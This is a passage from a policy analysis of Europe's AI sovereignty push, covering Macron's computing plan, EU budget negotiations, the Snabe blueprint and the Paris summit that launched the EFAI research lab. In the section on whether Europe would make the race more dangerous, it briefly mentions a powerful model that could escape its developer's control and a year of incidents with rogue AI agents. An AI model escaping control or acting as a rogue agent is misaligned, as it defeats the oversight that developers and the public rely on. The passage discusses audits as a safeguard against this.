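However, some of the inputs in the steering note are easier to withdraw than others. An American company can cut off a model or a cloud service within hours. Chips already in Europe would keep working after an export ban. An investor who has bought new shares can't demand the money back, and can only refuse to join the next round. Europe therefore has most reason to hurry with alternatives to American models and cloud services. To protect itself against losing them, it needs enough computing power under European control, and a good enough model, to keep hospitals, ministries and power companies running.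 It can do that without matching the United States.

Macron's programme of €50 billion over five years comes to €10 billion a year, and some of that would be private money. Microsoft planned to spend about seven times that annual amount on AI data centres in a single financial year. The programme won't close a gap of that size, but it might keep one or two European developers in business, and "stay in the competition" fairly describes that aim. The leaders didn't settle who would pay for it. EconoTimes noted that the leaders' account of the meeting didn't say how governments and private investors would split the cost.

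Together, the three claims make a better case for quickly building a modest reserve than for trying to catch up. A cut-off is a real danger today, and the money on offer is too small for catching up.

### Using other people's models instead

A rival view is that Europe would gain more by using existing models. For example, a law firm in Milan might pay €30 a month for each lawyer's AI subscription and save each lawyer an hour a day. If that hour is worth €50, the firm gains €1,000 per lawyer over 20 working days, while the supplier gets €30. It matters much more to Italy whether the firm uses AI, and whether its lawyers use it well, than whether the €30 goes to Paris or San Francisco.

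An increase of 0.1% in the EU's output would be worth more than €10 billion a year, which is about what Macron's programme would cost. Governments might get that increase sooner by training staff, tidying up hospital records and simplifying the rules for buying software than by buying data-centre chips that will be out of date in five years. The leaders did discuss wider use of AI by companies and public administrations, and the Commission planned an Apply AI Summit in Brussels four days after Dublin.

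Macron's supporters can reply that the more successful adoption is, the more dependent firms become and the more a cut-off would hurt them. If the Milan firm reorganises its work around one American model and dismisses its junior staff, the supplier can raise the price to €300 and the firm will probably pay. If Washington cuts off access to the model, the firm is worse off than if it had never adopted it.

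Spending on European capacity is then partly a form of insurance. As an illustration, if a cut-off would cost Europe €200 billion and had a 5% chance of happening in any year, the expected loss would be €10 billion a year, the same as the cost of Macron's programme. The programme would prevent only part of that loss, but the data centres would also earn rent in normal years. Nobody knows the real probability, and a government that puts it at 0.5% will reasonably conclude that Macron wants to spend too much on insurance.

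Open-weight models offer a compromise between the two positions. A hospital that has downloaded a model can run it in a European data centre for as long as it likes, and no foreign government can delete it. Even if the developer never releases another model, the hospital would have time to find a replacement. This weakens the case for subsidising a European rival to OpenAI, but not the case for European computing power, because the hospital still needs chips to run the model.

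The advocates of adoption are mostly right about the economics, because users get most of the gains and get them sooner. But adoption leaves Europe vulnerable to a sudden cut-off unless somebody there also has the chips and a model to fall back on. Governments can pay for both adoption and this fallback, as long as ministries don't have to wait for a European product before using AI. Strict rules favouring European suppliers could force them to wait.

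### Whether Europe would make the race more dangerous

Hinton's warning suggests a different objection, which applies even if Macron's plan works. Developers that fear falling behind have a reason to test their models less thoroughly and release them sooner, and a well-funded European competitor would add to that pressure. It would also be one more company whose most powerful model could escape its control or be stolen. Stanciuc described the Dublin meeting as coming after a year of incidents with rogue AI agents.

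According to Njeh, Macron said on 15 November that he would "never set the regulation agenda against the innovation agenda" because he thought people wouldn't use AI properly unless they trusted it. Costa made the same point about trust after the meeting: "Without trust, AI strategy cannot succeed."

On 9 November, four days before the Dublin meeting, several heads of state and government, AI safety institutes and companies signed a pledge by video conference, the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificiel* (2026). The signatories affirmed a shared interest in and responsibility for developing advanced AI safely. Macron said the pledge provided for common standards for checking models and common procedures for sharing information after a major incident. Independent auditors would examine models before release, and their findings would be public.

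Shared audits are a sensible response to a race because no developer loses ground by being careful if all of them have to wait. But if an audit takes two months, a developer that refuses it gains two months on the others, who will soon resent the delay. So the pledge depends heavily on who has signed it. Njeh named Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere. Those four don't include Google, which makes some of the strongest models, or any Chinese developer.

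Another reply is that Macron's plan probably adds little safety risk because Europe is weak in AI. Mistral is too far behind to set the pace for OpenAI, and a gigawatt in 2028 would be a small part of the world's capacity. Much of that gigawatt would go to inference, which doesn't produce more powerful models. But this reply works only while the plan falls short of its aims. If Mistral did go "further" and caught up with the leading companies, it would face the same temptation to hurry as they do.

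Supporters also argue that a country with its own developers has more say over international rules. That is plausible, since Washington and Beijing have less reason to listen to governments that only buy AI. But owning part of a developer can make a government more lenient toward it. The French state, through its public investment bank, and the Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund both hold stakes in Mistral. The Commission also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so an official who delays a Mistral release for safety reasons could lower the value of a public investment.

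The risk of an unsafe race is a reason to attach conditions to the money. Governments could require any developer that gets subsidised computing power to accept an independent audit before each major release. Macron has already proposed something similar, using the AI Act to require certification of models in the EU before children can use them. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed a voluntary charter along those lines.

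### What the leaders agreed

The leaders adopted no AI programme in Dublin and promised no new money. Costa said that Europe could lead and be sovereign in "key areas" of the AI value chain, which runs from chips and electricity to finished models. His wording allows for a strategy in which Europe doesn't make everything itself. EconoTimes reported that the official summary covered investment, infrastructure, energy, wider use of AI, safety, and the effects on jobs and society. No government has to act on the summary, because it only describes what the leaders discussed.

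Costa said the effects of AI on society would be a central theme of the EU's 2027 Social Summit, and that the leaders would return to AI on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen, a castle in Belgium. That is 12 weeks after the Dublin meeting and one day after the deadline for bids to build medium gigafactories, including any in France. Macron will have about three months left in office by then.

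## EU money after Dublin: the budget talks and the €500 billion estimate

Von der Leyen's estimate of at least €500 billion is two and a half times the target of InvestAI, the Commission's 2025 AI programme. The estimate is only a statement of need and commits no government to pay anything. The EU has not adopted it as a funding goal, according to EconoTimes' *Von der Leyen Cites at Least €500 Billion Computing Investment Need* (2026).

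### What the €500 billion would pay for

News organisations have described the estimate differently. B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026) presented it as investment in computing power that would help start-ups. trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) added the development of Europe's own top AI models, and Xinhua applied the figure to technological sovereignty in general. By the end of November, the estimate also covered mining the minerals needed for chips and supplying a great deal of energy, according to NewsIreland.EU.

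At Macron's figure of €50 billion per gigawatt, €500 billion would buy ten gigawatts of data centres if Europe spent all of it on them. The list also includes mines and power stations, and any money spent on those would leave less for data centres.

None of these accounts gives a period for the €500 billion. If von der Leyen meant by 2030, Europe would have to invest about €125 billion a year. Over the seven years of the next EU budget, it would be about €71 billion a year.

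She said most of the money should come from private investment and the rest from the next long-term budget, but she gave no exact split. If public money covered a third of the €500 billion, as in the gigafactory plan, that would be about €167 billion.

The inclusion of top models is a change from September. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reported that von der Leyen told the European Parliament that month that "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to get the most value from it. The two positions don't flatly contradict each other, because a good European model need not be the best in the world. But developing one costs far more than buying access to somebody else's.

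### The European Competitiveness Fund

Much of the EU's own contribution would have to come from the European Competitiveness Fund. The Commission proposed €410 billion for it in July 2025, within a €589.6 billion budget section for competitiveness, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes €410 billion Competitiveness Fund*. Zabala Innovation, a consultancy that advises companies on EU funding, puts the fund at only about €200 billion. Most of the difference is the €175 billion that the Commission proposed for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which keeps its own rules but is included in the larger figure.

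A little over €50 billion of the proposed fund was for digital technology. AI has no fixed share of this money, which also has to cover chips, cloud services and telecoms networks. Even if all of it went to AI, it would cover only about a tenth of von der Leyen's €500 billion, and investors or national governments would have to add about nine euros for each euro from the fund. The gigafactory plan requires two more euros for each public euro.

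The Commission would choose projects much as it does for research grants. It would publish a work programme, invite bids and have independent experts score them. It could then support the winners with grants, loans, guarantees or purchases of shares. Its proposal also allows for European preference, as Macron wants.

The EU divides most farm and regional money among countries in advance, so the Polish government knows roughly how much its farmers and regions will get over seven years. It can't predict how much Polish companies would win from the Competitiveness Fund, and it may well suspect that most of the AI money would go to France and Germany.

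The fund can't spend anything before the next EU budget starts in January 2028. If its first call opened that month and took as long as the gigafactory call, the Commission would choose the winners in the second half of 2028 and pay out most of the money in 2029 or later. That would be too late to build much of Macron's gigawatt by the end of 2028. The fund still needs a budget, and governments still need to agree its rules with the Parliament. They had agreed their negotiating position on the rules by June 2026, according to Osservatorio Balcani Caucaso Transeuropa's *EU budget*.

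### Farms, regions and the size of the budget

The Commission originally proposed a budget of €1.99 trillion. Germany, the Netherlands and other net contributors, which pay more into the budget than they get back, resisted it. They argue that defence and aid to Ukraine are already straining national budgets. In June, Sweden's EU minister, Jessica Rosencrantz, told Euronews (2026) that the total was "way too high" and that Sweden wanted about 1% of the EU's gross national income, which would be roughly €1.6 trillion.

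About 15 eastern and southern countries, including Italy, Spain and Poland, call themselves the "Friends of Cohesion" and want to protect regional and farm funds. In June Cyprus, which then chaired the talks, offered a compromise that suited them. It cut the total by only about 2%, mostly from the sections for competitiveness and foreign policy, according to Agence Europe's *MFF 2028-2034*. The Dutch called it a "no-go box", a pun on the "negotiating box" that sets out the budget figures. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, with support from Italy's Giorgia Meloni, liked the figures for farms and regions but complained that the overall budget was too small.

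Member states' positions in the budget talks make it harder to secure EU money for AI. Sweden welcomed the focus on competitiveness and security, and Germany was among the countries that made a more modern budget a condition of any deal, according to IDDRI's *EU's Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034*. But these countries want a smaller total budget, while those that want a bigger one mostly want it for farms and regions. When the chair looks for a compromise, new programmes are the easiest to cut because no one has received money from them yet.

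France wants a larger budget for AI and other strategic technologies, but it also defends farm spending. Macron objected that the Commission's plan did not address farmers' income guarantee, according to Agence Europe's *Rebates put on hold in negotiations for MFF 2028-2034*. France could have both in a budget of €2 trillion, but in a smaller one, securing more money for farmers makes it harder to fund data centres.

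Ireland took over the chair in July and has a similar conflict. Its October compromise reduced the total to €1.83 trillion, but in late November Micheál Martin was fighting cuts to farm spending.

### Costa's compromise and the November summit

On 21 November, eight days after Dublin, Costa proposed a budget of €1.78 trillion, 10% less than the Commission had proposed. The lower total of €1.73 trillion in the Council of the EU's text of the June compromise evidently excludes future inflation. Under Costa's proposal, competitiveness spending would still be 120% higher than in the current budget, defence spending 232% higher and Horizon Europe 57% higher, according to The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026).

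Costa limited the cost to governments by raising their average contribution only from 0.80% to 0.82% of national income. Five new sources of EU revenue would supply much of the rest, including levies on tobacco, electronic waste and the digital revenues of large companies. Martin rejected the digital levy, which would fall heavily on American technology companies.

France rejected the proposal the same day (Gaveas, *Προϋπολογισμός ΕΕ 2028–2034*, 2026), and so did the European People's Party, the largest group in the European Parliament. Members of the Parliament then warned Costa that they would not approve a budget unless it was bigger (Euronews, *MEPs warn Costa*, 2026). Costa therefore had to satisfy a Swedish government that wanted a smaller budget, a Parliament that wanted a larger one, and a French president who wanted more money for two competing purposes.

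The leaders met in Brussels on 26 and 27 November. Costa had planned this extra summit since January as a step towards a budget deal by the end of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *António Costa plans extraordinary European summit in late November* (2026). The leaders stuck to their red lines and reached no deal. It was seriously in doubt whether they would agree before the new year, according to Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026).

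The financing proposal that von der Leyen promised in Dublin for "the next meeting" does not appear to have come either. The European Council's official agenda (2026) listed the long-term budget, money for Ukraine and the leadership of the European Central Bank, but not AI or technological sovereignty. She may have meant the regular December summit, or the leaders' next discussion of AI in February. Either way, she would have struggled to present a plan that relied on the EU budget while leaders couldn't agree on its size.

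A deal may get harder to reach in 2027, when France, Italy, Poland and Spain are due to hold national elections. A prime minister who needs farmers' votes that spring will be reluctant to give up farm funding to pay for AI chips.

### The case for and against joint borrowing

If governments won't pay more into the budget, the EU could borrow. Besides meeting the investor demand that Macron cited in Antwerp, borrowing would let the EU build data centres now and pay for them over the years in which companies use them. It would also help countries such as Latvia that can't afford to subsidise their own AI companies on the scale that Germany can.

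Macron can also point to a precedent more recent than the pandemic. According to AllMind AI's *EU summit*, EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion together for Ukraine in 2026 and 2027, with opt-outs for Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. The opt-outs suggest that the other governments can borrow together even if a few are reluctant.

Opt-outs would be less useful for AI, where Germany is the main obstacle. The EU can borrow cheaply partly because investors trust the German government to pay its share. If Germany opted out, the remaining countries, whose finances are weaker overall, would have to guarantee more of the debt and would probably pay a higher interest rate.

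The best argument against joint borrowing for AI is that chips soon go out of date. If the EU borrowed €50 billion at an illustrative 3% interest rate, repaying it over 30 years would cost about €2.6 billion a year. After five years, when the chips were out of date, the EU would still owe €44 billion. Repaying the loan within five years would avoid this but cost €10.9 billion a year, slightly more than paying for Macron's programme as it went along.

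Repaying past borrowing also takes money from future budgets. The Commission's *An ambitious budget for a stronger Europe* put its €2 trillion plan at 1.26% of the EU's income, while The Brussels Times' *EUCO President Costa wants to cut EU budget by over €200 billion* (2026) put it at 1.16%. The lower figure probably excludes repayments of the pandemic debt. If so, those repayments would total about €160 billion over seven years, roughly three times the Competitiveness Fund's money for digital technology.

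All 27 countries would repay the debt, but most of the money would probably go to those with strong AI companies, such as France, where Mistral is based. Spain or Latvia might reasonably ask for a guaranteed share, which would spread the data centres more widely and make them less useful for training a leading model.

Joint borrowing makes more sense for power lines, substations and buildings. Europe needs those before it can use more chips, and they will still be useful when today's chips are obsolete. Private companies could buy the chips and take the risk that the chips lose value. Germany might still refuse, but this would remove its best objection.

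### What France can afford

Macron needs European money partly because France has little to spend. Its deficit was 5.8% of GDP in 2024, nearly twice the EU's 3% limit, and its public debt was about 113% of GDP. The French parliament brought down two prime ministers over their plans to reduce the deficit, Michel Barnier in December 2024 and François Bayrou in September 2025. Macron has no majority in parliament to approve a large new programme.

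A country of France's size could conceivably pay these amounts. If governments paid a third of Macron's €50 billion, as in the gigafactory plan, they would need about €3.3 billion a year for five years. That is around 0.1% of the French economy, but each year's payment would exceed the €2.5 billion that an MP said France had spent on AI in total since 2018. To pay it alone, France would have to cut other spending or borrow more, and its lenders and the Commission are already watching its deficit.

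A larger EU budget would cost France less. If France's contribution rose by the average in Costa's proposal, the country would pay about €600 million more a year, close to the €655 million that the government announced for AI in June. As Germans have noticed, joint debt for grants also appeals to Macron because it doesn't appear in France's own debt figures, although French taxpayers would still repay part of it.

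### The envoy's blueprint

On 30 November, three days after the Brussels summit, the Commission received a blueprint from Jim Hagemann Snabe, a Danish technology executive and its special envoy for industrial AI. Snabe had been due to deliver a conventional report in March 2027 but decided that AI was moving too fast to wait, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). He said Europe had 12 to 18 months to build up momentum. That period ends between late 2027 and mid-2028, when the Competitiveness Fund would have barely opened, even on schedule.

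Snabe thinks Europe is far behind the United States and China in developing AI but can still gain a lot from using it. In September he had told the EU's commissioners to use AI to raise productivity rather than chase American and Chinese models (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU’s AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI*). The blueprint names six sectors for this, including health and transport. It also recommends a European chip design house, and European language and industrial models for research and cybersecurity.

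Its most ambitious recommendation is to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing power from under 5% to 15% by 2030. This fits the emphasis on using AI, because running it all day in hospitals and factories across the continent would take a lot of chips for inference. The group around Philippe Aghion and Margrethe Vestager had proposed the same target in September.

NewsIreland.EU called the 15% a target that the EU had set, and *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (Cuomo, 2026) presented it as the Commission's plan. But the blueprint is a non-binding roadmap (The News International, *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race*, 2026), so it doesn't require any government to build anything.

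### How fast Europe would have to grow

Tripling a share is much harder than tripling capacity, because the rest of the world keeps building. Suppose that Europe has a share s of the world's computing power and wants a share t after n years, while world capacity grows g-fold a year. European capacity must then grow each year by a factor of

g × (t/s)^(1/n)

With s = 5%, t = 15% and n = 4, Europe has to triple its share in four years, or increase it about 1.32-fold each year. If world capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, European capacity has to grow about 3.3-fold a year (2.5 × 1.32). After four years, the world would have 39 times as much computing power as now, and Europe 117 times as much. If European capacity also grew 2.5-fold a year, its share would stay at 5%.

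The target and the date come from the blueprint, but the other inputs are assumptions. Europe's share is an estimate, and n = 4 assumes that the work starts now and ends in late 2030. The annual growth factor of 2.5 comes from Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), which measures the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, not of all the chips installed. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the installed total grows at nearly the same rate, so 2.5 is a reasonable approximation. But companies also retire old chips, and some new ones can't be used until a building or grid connection is ready. Sales also may not keep growing this fast until 2030, especially after the autumn's fall in AI shares.

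| Assumption changed | Growth Europe needs each year |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3-fold |
| World capacity grows 2-fold a year | 2.6-fold |
| World capacity grows 3-fold a year | 3.9-fold |
| Europe starts from 4% | 3.5-fold |
| Europe's share stays at 5% until the end of 2028 | 4.3-fold |

The last row is the most worrying because it is close to the gigafactories' timetable. Unless private companies build much faster, Europe would have about two years to triple its share.

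A 117-fold increase in computing power takes far less than 117 times the electricity, because newer chips do more work per watt. One Vera Rubin chip equals 7.26 H100s under the scores in the gigafactory call. If it draws twice as much power, it does about 3.6 times as much work per watt, and Europe would need about 32 times its present electrical capacity for AI. Doan and colleagues estimated that capacity at a quarter of a gigawatt, so Europe would need about 8 gigawatts, which would cost roughly €400 billion at Macron's price per gigawatt.

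So €500 billion is a plausible price for the 15% target, with some left over for energy and minerals. But it could be far too low, because the quarter of a gigawatt is an estimate from February 2025. If Europe already has twice that, the cost doubles to about €800 billion. Macron's gigawatt would meet an eighth of Europe's need on the lower estimate and a sixteenth on the higher one.

Private projects could supply much of this. If developers in France used all their sites with grid commitments, 5.8 gigawatts in total, for AI by 2030, Europe would be most of the way to 8 gigawatts with very little EU money. However, foreign companies would probably own most of the data centres.

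## The Paris technology summit of 2 December 2026

Five days after the Brussels budget summit ended without a deal, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted a smaller meeting in Paris that didn't need all 27 EU governments to agree. France and the Netherlands had been working towards it since 2 September, when they held a dialogue on technology. In a joint statement that day, published by the Dutch government, they called "public-private cooperation among willing countries" essential.

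### Why France and the Netherlands didn't wait for everyone

The two governments had already signed an innovation pact in April 2023. *The Dutch-French Innovation Pact*, by the Dutch employers' organisation VNO-NCW, describes the pact as unusual because VNO-NCW and its French counterpart, Medef, play a leading role in it. The September statement gave companies a similar role in the wider European effort. Industry would propose projects and investments, while governments and the Commission would remove obstacles.

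They had in mind the companies of the European Tech Creators Coalition. Seven chief executives set out its case in a joint op-ed in 2026, Ericsson's *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*. They run Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML, the telecoms equipment makers Ericsson and Nokia, Mistral, the software company SAP and the engineering group Siemens. The seven companies have combined revenues of €417 billion and spend more than €40 billion a year on research and development. The executives complained of a crisis "largely of our own making" and offered to support "those European leaders willing to take bold action".

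Macron had an obvious reason to accept. Any one of the 27 governments can block the EU's long-term budget, and Germany had already refused to borrow jointly. But a government can lend a laboratory time on its supercomputer, or bring BMW and Mistral together, without a new EU law. Even enhanced cooperation, which Macron threatened to use in February, requires at least nine countries, and the laboratory that came out of the Paris summit has seven.

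The partnership with the Netherlands was also useful in itself. In February, several northern governments had called European preference harmful, but in September the Dutch government supported "targeted and proportionate European content criteria" for public purchasing and subsidies in the digital sector. Macron might think that covers most cloud contracts, while Jetten might mean only a few defence systems. The two governments also agreed to "double down" on developing advanced AI models in Europe and securing access to them.

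A small group can't spend the EU budget, change the law on public purchasing or merge 27 capital markets. The seven countries behind the laboratory have about 60% of the EU's population, but they would need at least eight more governments for a qualified majority. Countries outside the group may also become less cooperative. If the Commission asks Spain to give up regional funds to finance AI, Spain can reasonably object to paying for a programme that other countries designed around their own companies.

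Supporters can point to Schengen, the area without passport checks, which five countries started in 1985 and most of the EU later joined. The later members joined because they saw that it worked and could have the same benefit on the same terms. A laboratory with a fixed amount of computing time is harder to share because every new member's researchers would want some of it, so new members would have to bring more chips.

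### What the eight companies promised

BMW joined the seven companies for the summit at the Élysée, the French president's official residence. Von der Leyen, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Croatian Prime Minister Andrej Plenković also attended. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* listed four joint projects, and *Intelligence artificielle* (Yehaiten, 2026) added some detail about the aircraft.

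| Companies | What they promised | What they still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral and ASML | computing capacity in Europe for advanced AI models | its size, place and cost |
| Airbus, ASML, BMW and Siemens | large centres to design AI chips for cars, aircraft and robots | where the centres will be, and who will make the chips |
| Airbus and Mistral | AI to help design, certify and produce low-emission aircraft | the value and length of the contract |
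| BMW, Mistral and Siemens | AI models for vehicle design, testing and safety simulations | the value of the contract, and who will own the models |

Neither account gives a sum of money for any of the four companies, or names a project for Ericsson, Nokia or SAP. The promises are statements of intent by companies that could afford to carry them out, but they are weaker than most of those behind the €109 billion of February 2025, which had amounts attached.

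The computing project would do the most to meet Macron's request for computing power. Mistral has some experience of this kind of work. It runs one of the largest AI data centres in the EU, according to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, an Associated Press report by McNeil (2026). ASML doesn't make AI chips, so it would presumably contribute money or buy some of the computing time. It is a large shareholder in Mistral, so it might have done this without a summit.

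McNeil also cited a Commission report which found that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China. Electricity is still a fairly small part of a data centre's costs, because the chips are so expensive. A 100-megawatt site that paid €50 more per megawatt-hour than an American rival would pay about €44 million extra a year if it ran constantly at full power. At Macron's price the site would cost €5 billion to build, or €1 billion a year over five years, so the more expensive electricity would add about 4% to that annual cost.

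The chip design centres follow a recommendation made two days earlier by Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's AI envoy. They would work on chips that run AI inside a product. A car, for example, has to recognise a cyclist without the delay of sending data to a data centre, and its chip has to survive heat and vibration while using little power. BMW and Airbus know these requirements better than Nvidia does. But the new chips wouldn't replace the Nvidia chips that Mistral uses to train its models. The centres would also only design chips, so unless Europe builds factories too, the companies may have to send their most advanced designs to Taiwan for manufacture.

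In the two engineering projects, AI would mostly save time on simulation. To test a new wing, an engineer uses a computer to calculate how air flows around it, which can take hours for each shape. A company that has kept the results of 50,000 such calculations can train a model on them to estimate the result for a new shape in seconds. The estimate is less accurate, so engineers use it to sort through thousands of shapes and run the full calculation only on the best few. BMW could sort through designs for a car's frame in the same way before it simulates crashes in detail and, much later, crash-tests a real car.

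Aircraft certification will be slower to change. A safety authority has to be confident that the wing won't fail, and it can't accept a model's estimate just because the model has usually been right.

These two projects suit Mistral. The models need years of private test results from Airbus and BMW. No American developer can collect these results from the internet, and neither company wants a rival to see them. A supplier that can install its model on the customer's own machines has an advantage here, even if its general chatbot is weaker. González (2026) reported in *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial* that the leaders in Paris saw industry as Europe's main competitive advantage, and they are probably right about this kind of work.

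The French presidency estimated that the eight companies' projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to the EU's GDP by 2030 to 2035. Yehaiten pointed out that this is a projection, not a result. The amount is close to 1% of the EU's annual output and more than a third of the combined revenue of the seven companies that signed the op-ed, so most of it would have to come from their suppliers, customers and other companies that copy them. Without a budget or a start date for the projects, it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the gain to within €100 billion.

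Another 80 companies presented around 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total, an average of about €100 million per project. That is enough for a factory's robots or a small data centre. Some of the companies may still be looking for the money, so this total could also shrink.

### The Paris call and the companies' conditions

The summit also produced a text, the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026). It has four parts:

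1. "A shared ambition"
2. "Industrial projects show both the opportunity and the challenge"
3. "Conditions for success"
4. "A joint call for action"

As in a negotiation, the companies and governments begin with what they both want and offer the projects as evidence that it is possible. They then set out the conditions before calling for action.

The chief executives' op-ed is the clearest guide to the conditions the companies want. The executives asked for simpler digital rules that act as "agile guardrails", so that a company building AI into a machine doesn't have to satisfy several overlapping laws. They also wanted the EU to complete its single capital market, support a few "breakthrough flagship projects" and make mergers easier. Their other requests were for more use of trusted technology, closer links between civilian and military research, and a permanent forum for business and political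 leaders. In Paris, according to González, the large companies asked for faster bureaucracy and more resources for technological infrastructure.

Some of these requests would help almost everyone. If two laws require a robot maker to document the same risk in different formats, combining the forms saves money without making anyone less safe. The call for easier mergers is more obviously in the companies' own interest. A larger European company can spend more on research, but its customers have fewer suppliers and may pay higher prices. A start-up that hoped to sell to four competing companies might find only two. The EU could allow a merger if the companies face strong American and Chinese rivals in Europe, since those rivals would limit price increases, but this argument is weaker if European preference then keeps the rivals out of the market.

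The proposed forum has a similar problem. Politicians would learn sooner that a rule was unworkable, but the forum's members would come from large, established companies, because a founder with 12 employees can't send somebody to Brussels every month. If the forum helps choose the flagship projects, it will tend to choose ones that involve its own members.

Macron and Jetten also can't grant most of these requests, which require changes to EU law. The companies came to Paris partly because the 27 governments were slow, but many of their conditions for success still depend on those governments. The coalition can't vote in the governments' place, but it can put pressure on them, since a minister will listen to an employer the size of Siemens.

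### EFAI, a research laboratory without shareholders

The most concrete result was the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission. The French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) described a venture that pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gave its expected start as the second quarter of 2027, around the time Macron leaves office.

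EFAI will be a non-profit, so its funders won't own shares or receive dividends. That makes it easier to spend three years on an idea that may fail. CFG, a Brussels think tank, made this case for the European Frontier AI Initiative, an earlier French and German plan that the Commission supported. The initiative was also meant to be a public-private non-profit, and was due to start in early 2026. EFAI may well be the same project under a new name, in which case it is already more than a year late.

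The laboratory is to study new designs for AI models, including models of the physical world, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026). While a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, a model of the physical world learns to predict what will happen next in a place, such as whether a cup will slide or tip over if a robot pushes it near the top. A robot with such a model can predict the results of several movements before it acts and choose one that won't tip the cup over. This would be useful to companies such as Siemens and BMW, which want AI in machines.

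Europe has a good strategic reason to look for new designs. If the best way to improve AI is to train today's kind of model with ever more chips, Europe will stay behind as long as it has fewer of them. A different design that needed a tenth of the computing power would change that. Nobody knows whether such a design exists, and American and Chinese laboratories are looking for it with much larger budgets.

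Open research makes this gamble less likely to succeed. Le Fil IA described EFAI as a laboratory for open research, which normally means publishing the results. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. If EFAI published a discovery in full, OpenAI could read it the same day and apply it with far more chips. But good researchers often want to publish, and a laboratory that kept everything secret would find it harder to hire them. It would also have less to offer the seven countries' universities, which are supporting it with public computing time. EFAI could compromise by giving European companies a few months' head start, but they would need enough chips to use it.

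Less is known about who will decide such things. EFAI has an advisory committee that includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). But an advisory committee can't settle a dispute between, for example, a German ministry that wants robot research and a private funder that wants a language model, so whoever allocates the computing time will have most of the power.

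### What €1 billion and 100 million GPU-hours would buy

Telecompaper reported initial funding of over €1 billion. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) put the private commitments at €800 million over five years, in addition to public computing time. This fits the French presidency's description of public chips and private money, but the two totals are hard to reconcile with a third reported figure, 100 million GPU-hours a year.

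That last figure comes from Le Fil IA, whose AI agents wrote it up from an article on the French site FrenchWeb, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, EFAI would receive 500 million GPU-hours over five years. At an illustrative €2 an hour, these would be worth €1 billion by themselves, and the whole venture would be worth €1.8 billion. If the "over €1 billion" includes all the computing time, the governments have valued it at only about 40 cents an hour. The likeliest explanations are that most of the computing comes on top of the billion, or that somebody has counted only the first year of it. (€800 million plus one year at €2 an hour is exactly €1 billion, though this may be a coincidence.)

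A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours is the work of about 11,400 chips running all year without a break:

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400

In practice EFAI would need access to more chips than that, because some are always idle or under repair. If each chip draws two kilowatts, together they would use about 23 megawatts, or just over 2% of the gigawatt Macron wants.

McNeil reported that a gigafactory would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, almost nine times as many as EFAI. But the gigafactory call sets its minimums in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, and a figure in GPU-hours doesn't specify the chip. If EFAI's chips were all H100s, it would have less than half of what a medium gigafactory needs to open. If they were Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, each equivalent to 7.26 H100s, it would have the equivalent of 83,000 H100s, more than the minimum for a medium gigafactory at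 full size. Europe's public supercomputers mostly contain older chips, so the H100 comparison is probably closer, at least for the early years.

The allocation is still generous for research. Each year, EFAI could do nearly 14 training runs of 7.2 million GPU-hours, the size of the example at the start of this account, or thousands of small experiments to find out which designs are worth testing in a large run.

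The chips may also be scattered. If the seven countries supplied equal shares, EFAI would have only about 1,600 chips in each. A discovery that works in a small model often fails in a large one, so at some point EFAI will need several thousand chips in one place for a month or more. A government may be reluctant to clear a supercomputer for that long if its own weather forecasters and chemists also use it.

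The €800 million comes to €160 million a year. If a leading researcher costs €500,000 a year (an invented figure, and less than some American companies pay), 200 of them would use €100 million of that. The remaining €60 million would have to cover engineers, data, buildings and any extra chips. CFG, citing estimates by Epoch AI, warned that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets would be able to train leading models. EFAI's budget reaches a billion only over several years, and EFAI would have to spend nearly all of that money on one model.

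EFAI's budget looks large for an academic laboratory but small for a rival to OpenAI. Telecompaper described it as a laboratory for "frontier AI models", meaning the most capable ones, but with this budget it would do better to concentrate on new designs. If one of them works, somebody else will have to pay to build it at full size. Hürriyet Daily News described a collaboration among the same seven countries as intended to foster start-ups, which could raise the money by selling shares, as a non-profit can't.

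### The results against the Dublin requests

Nineteen days before the summit, Macron had asked for computing power, capital and customers for European AI companies, and for faster decisions.

Mistral and ASML's project is the only one that would directly supply an AI company with computing power, and its size is unknown. EFAI's GPU-hours will go to researchers, whose discoveries might later benefit Mistral, but Mistral can't use the hours to serve its customers. Nobody in Paris announced a reserved share of Europe's data centres for European users, which Macron had wanted in November.

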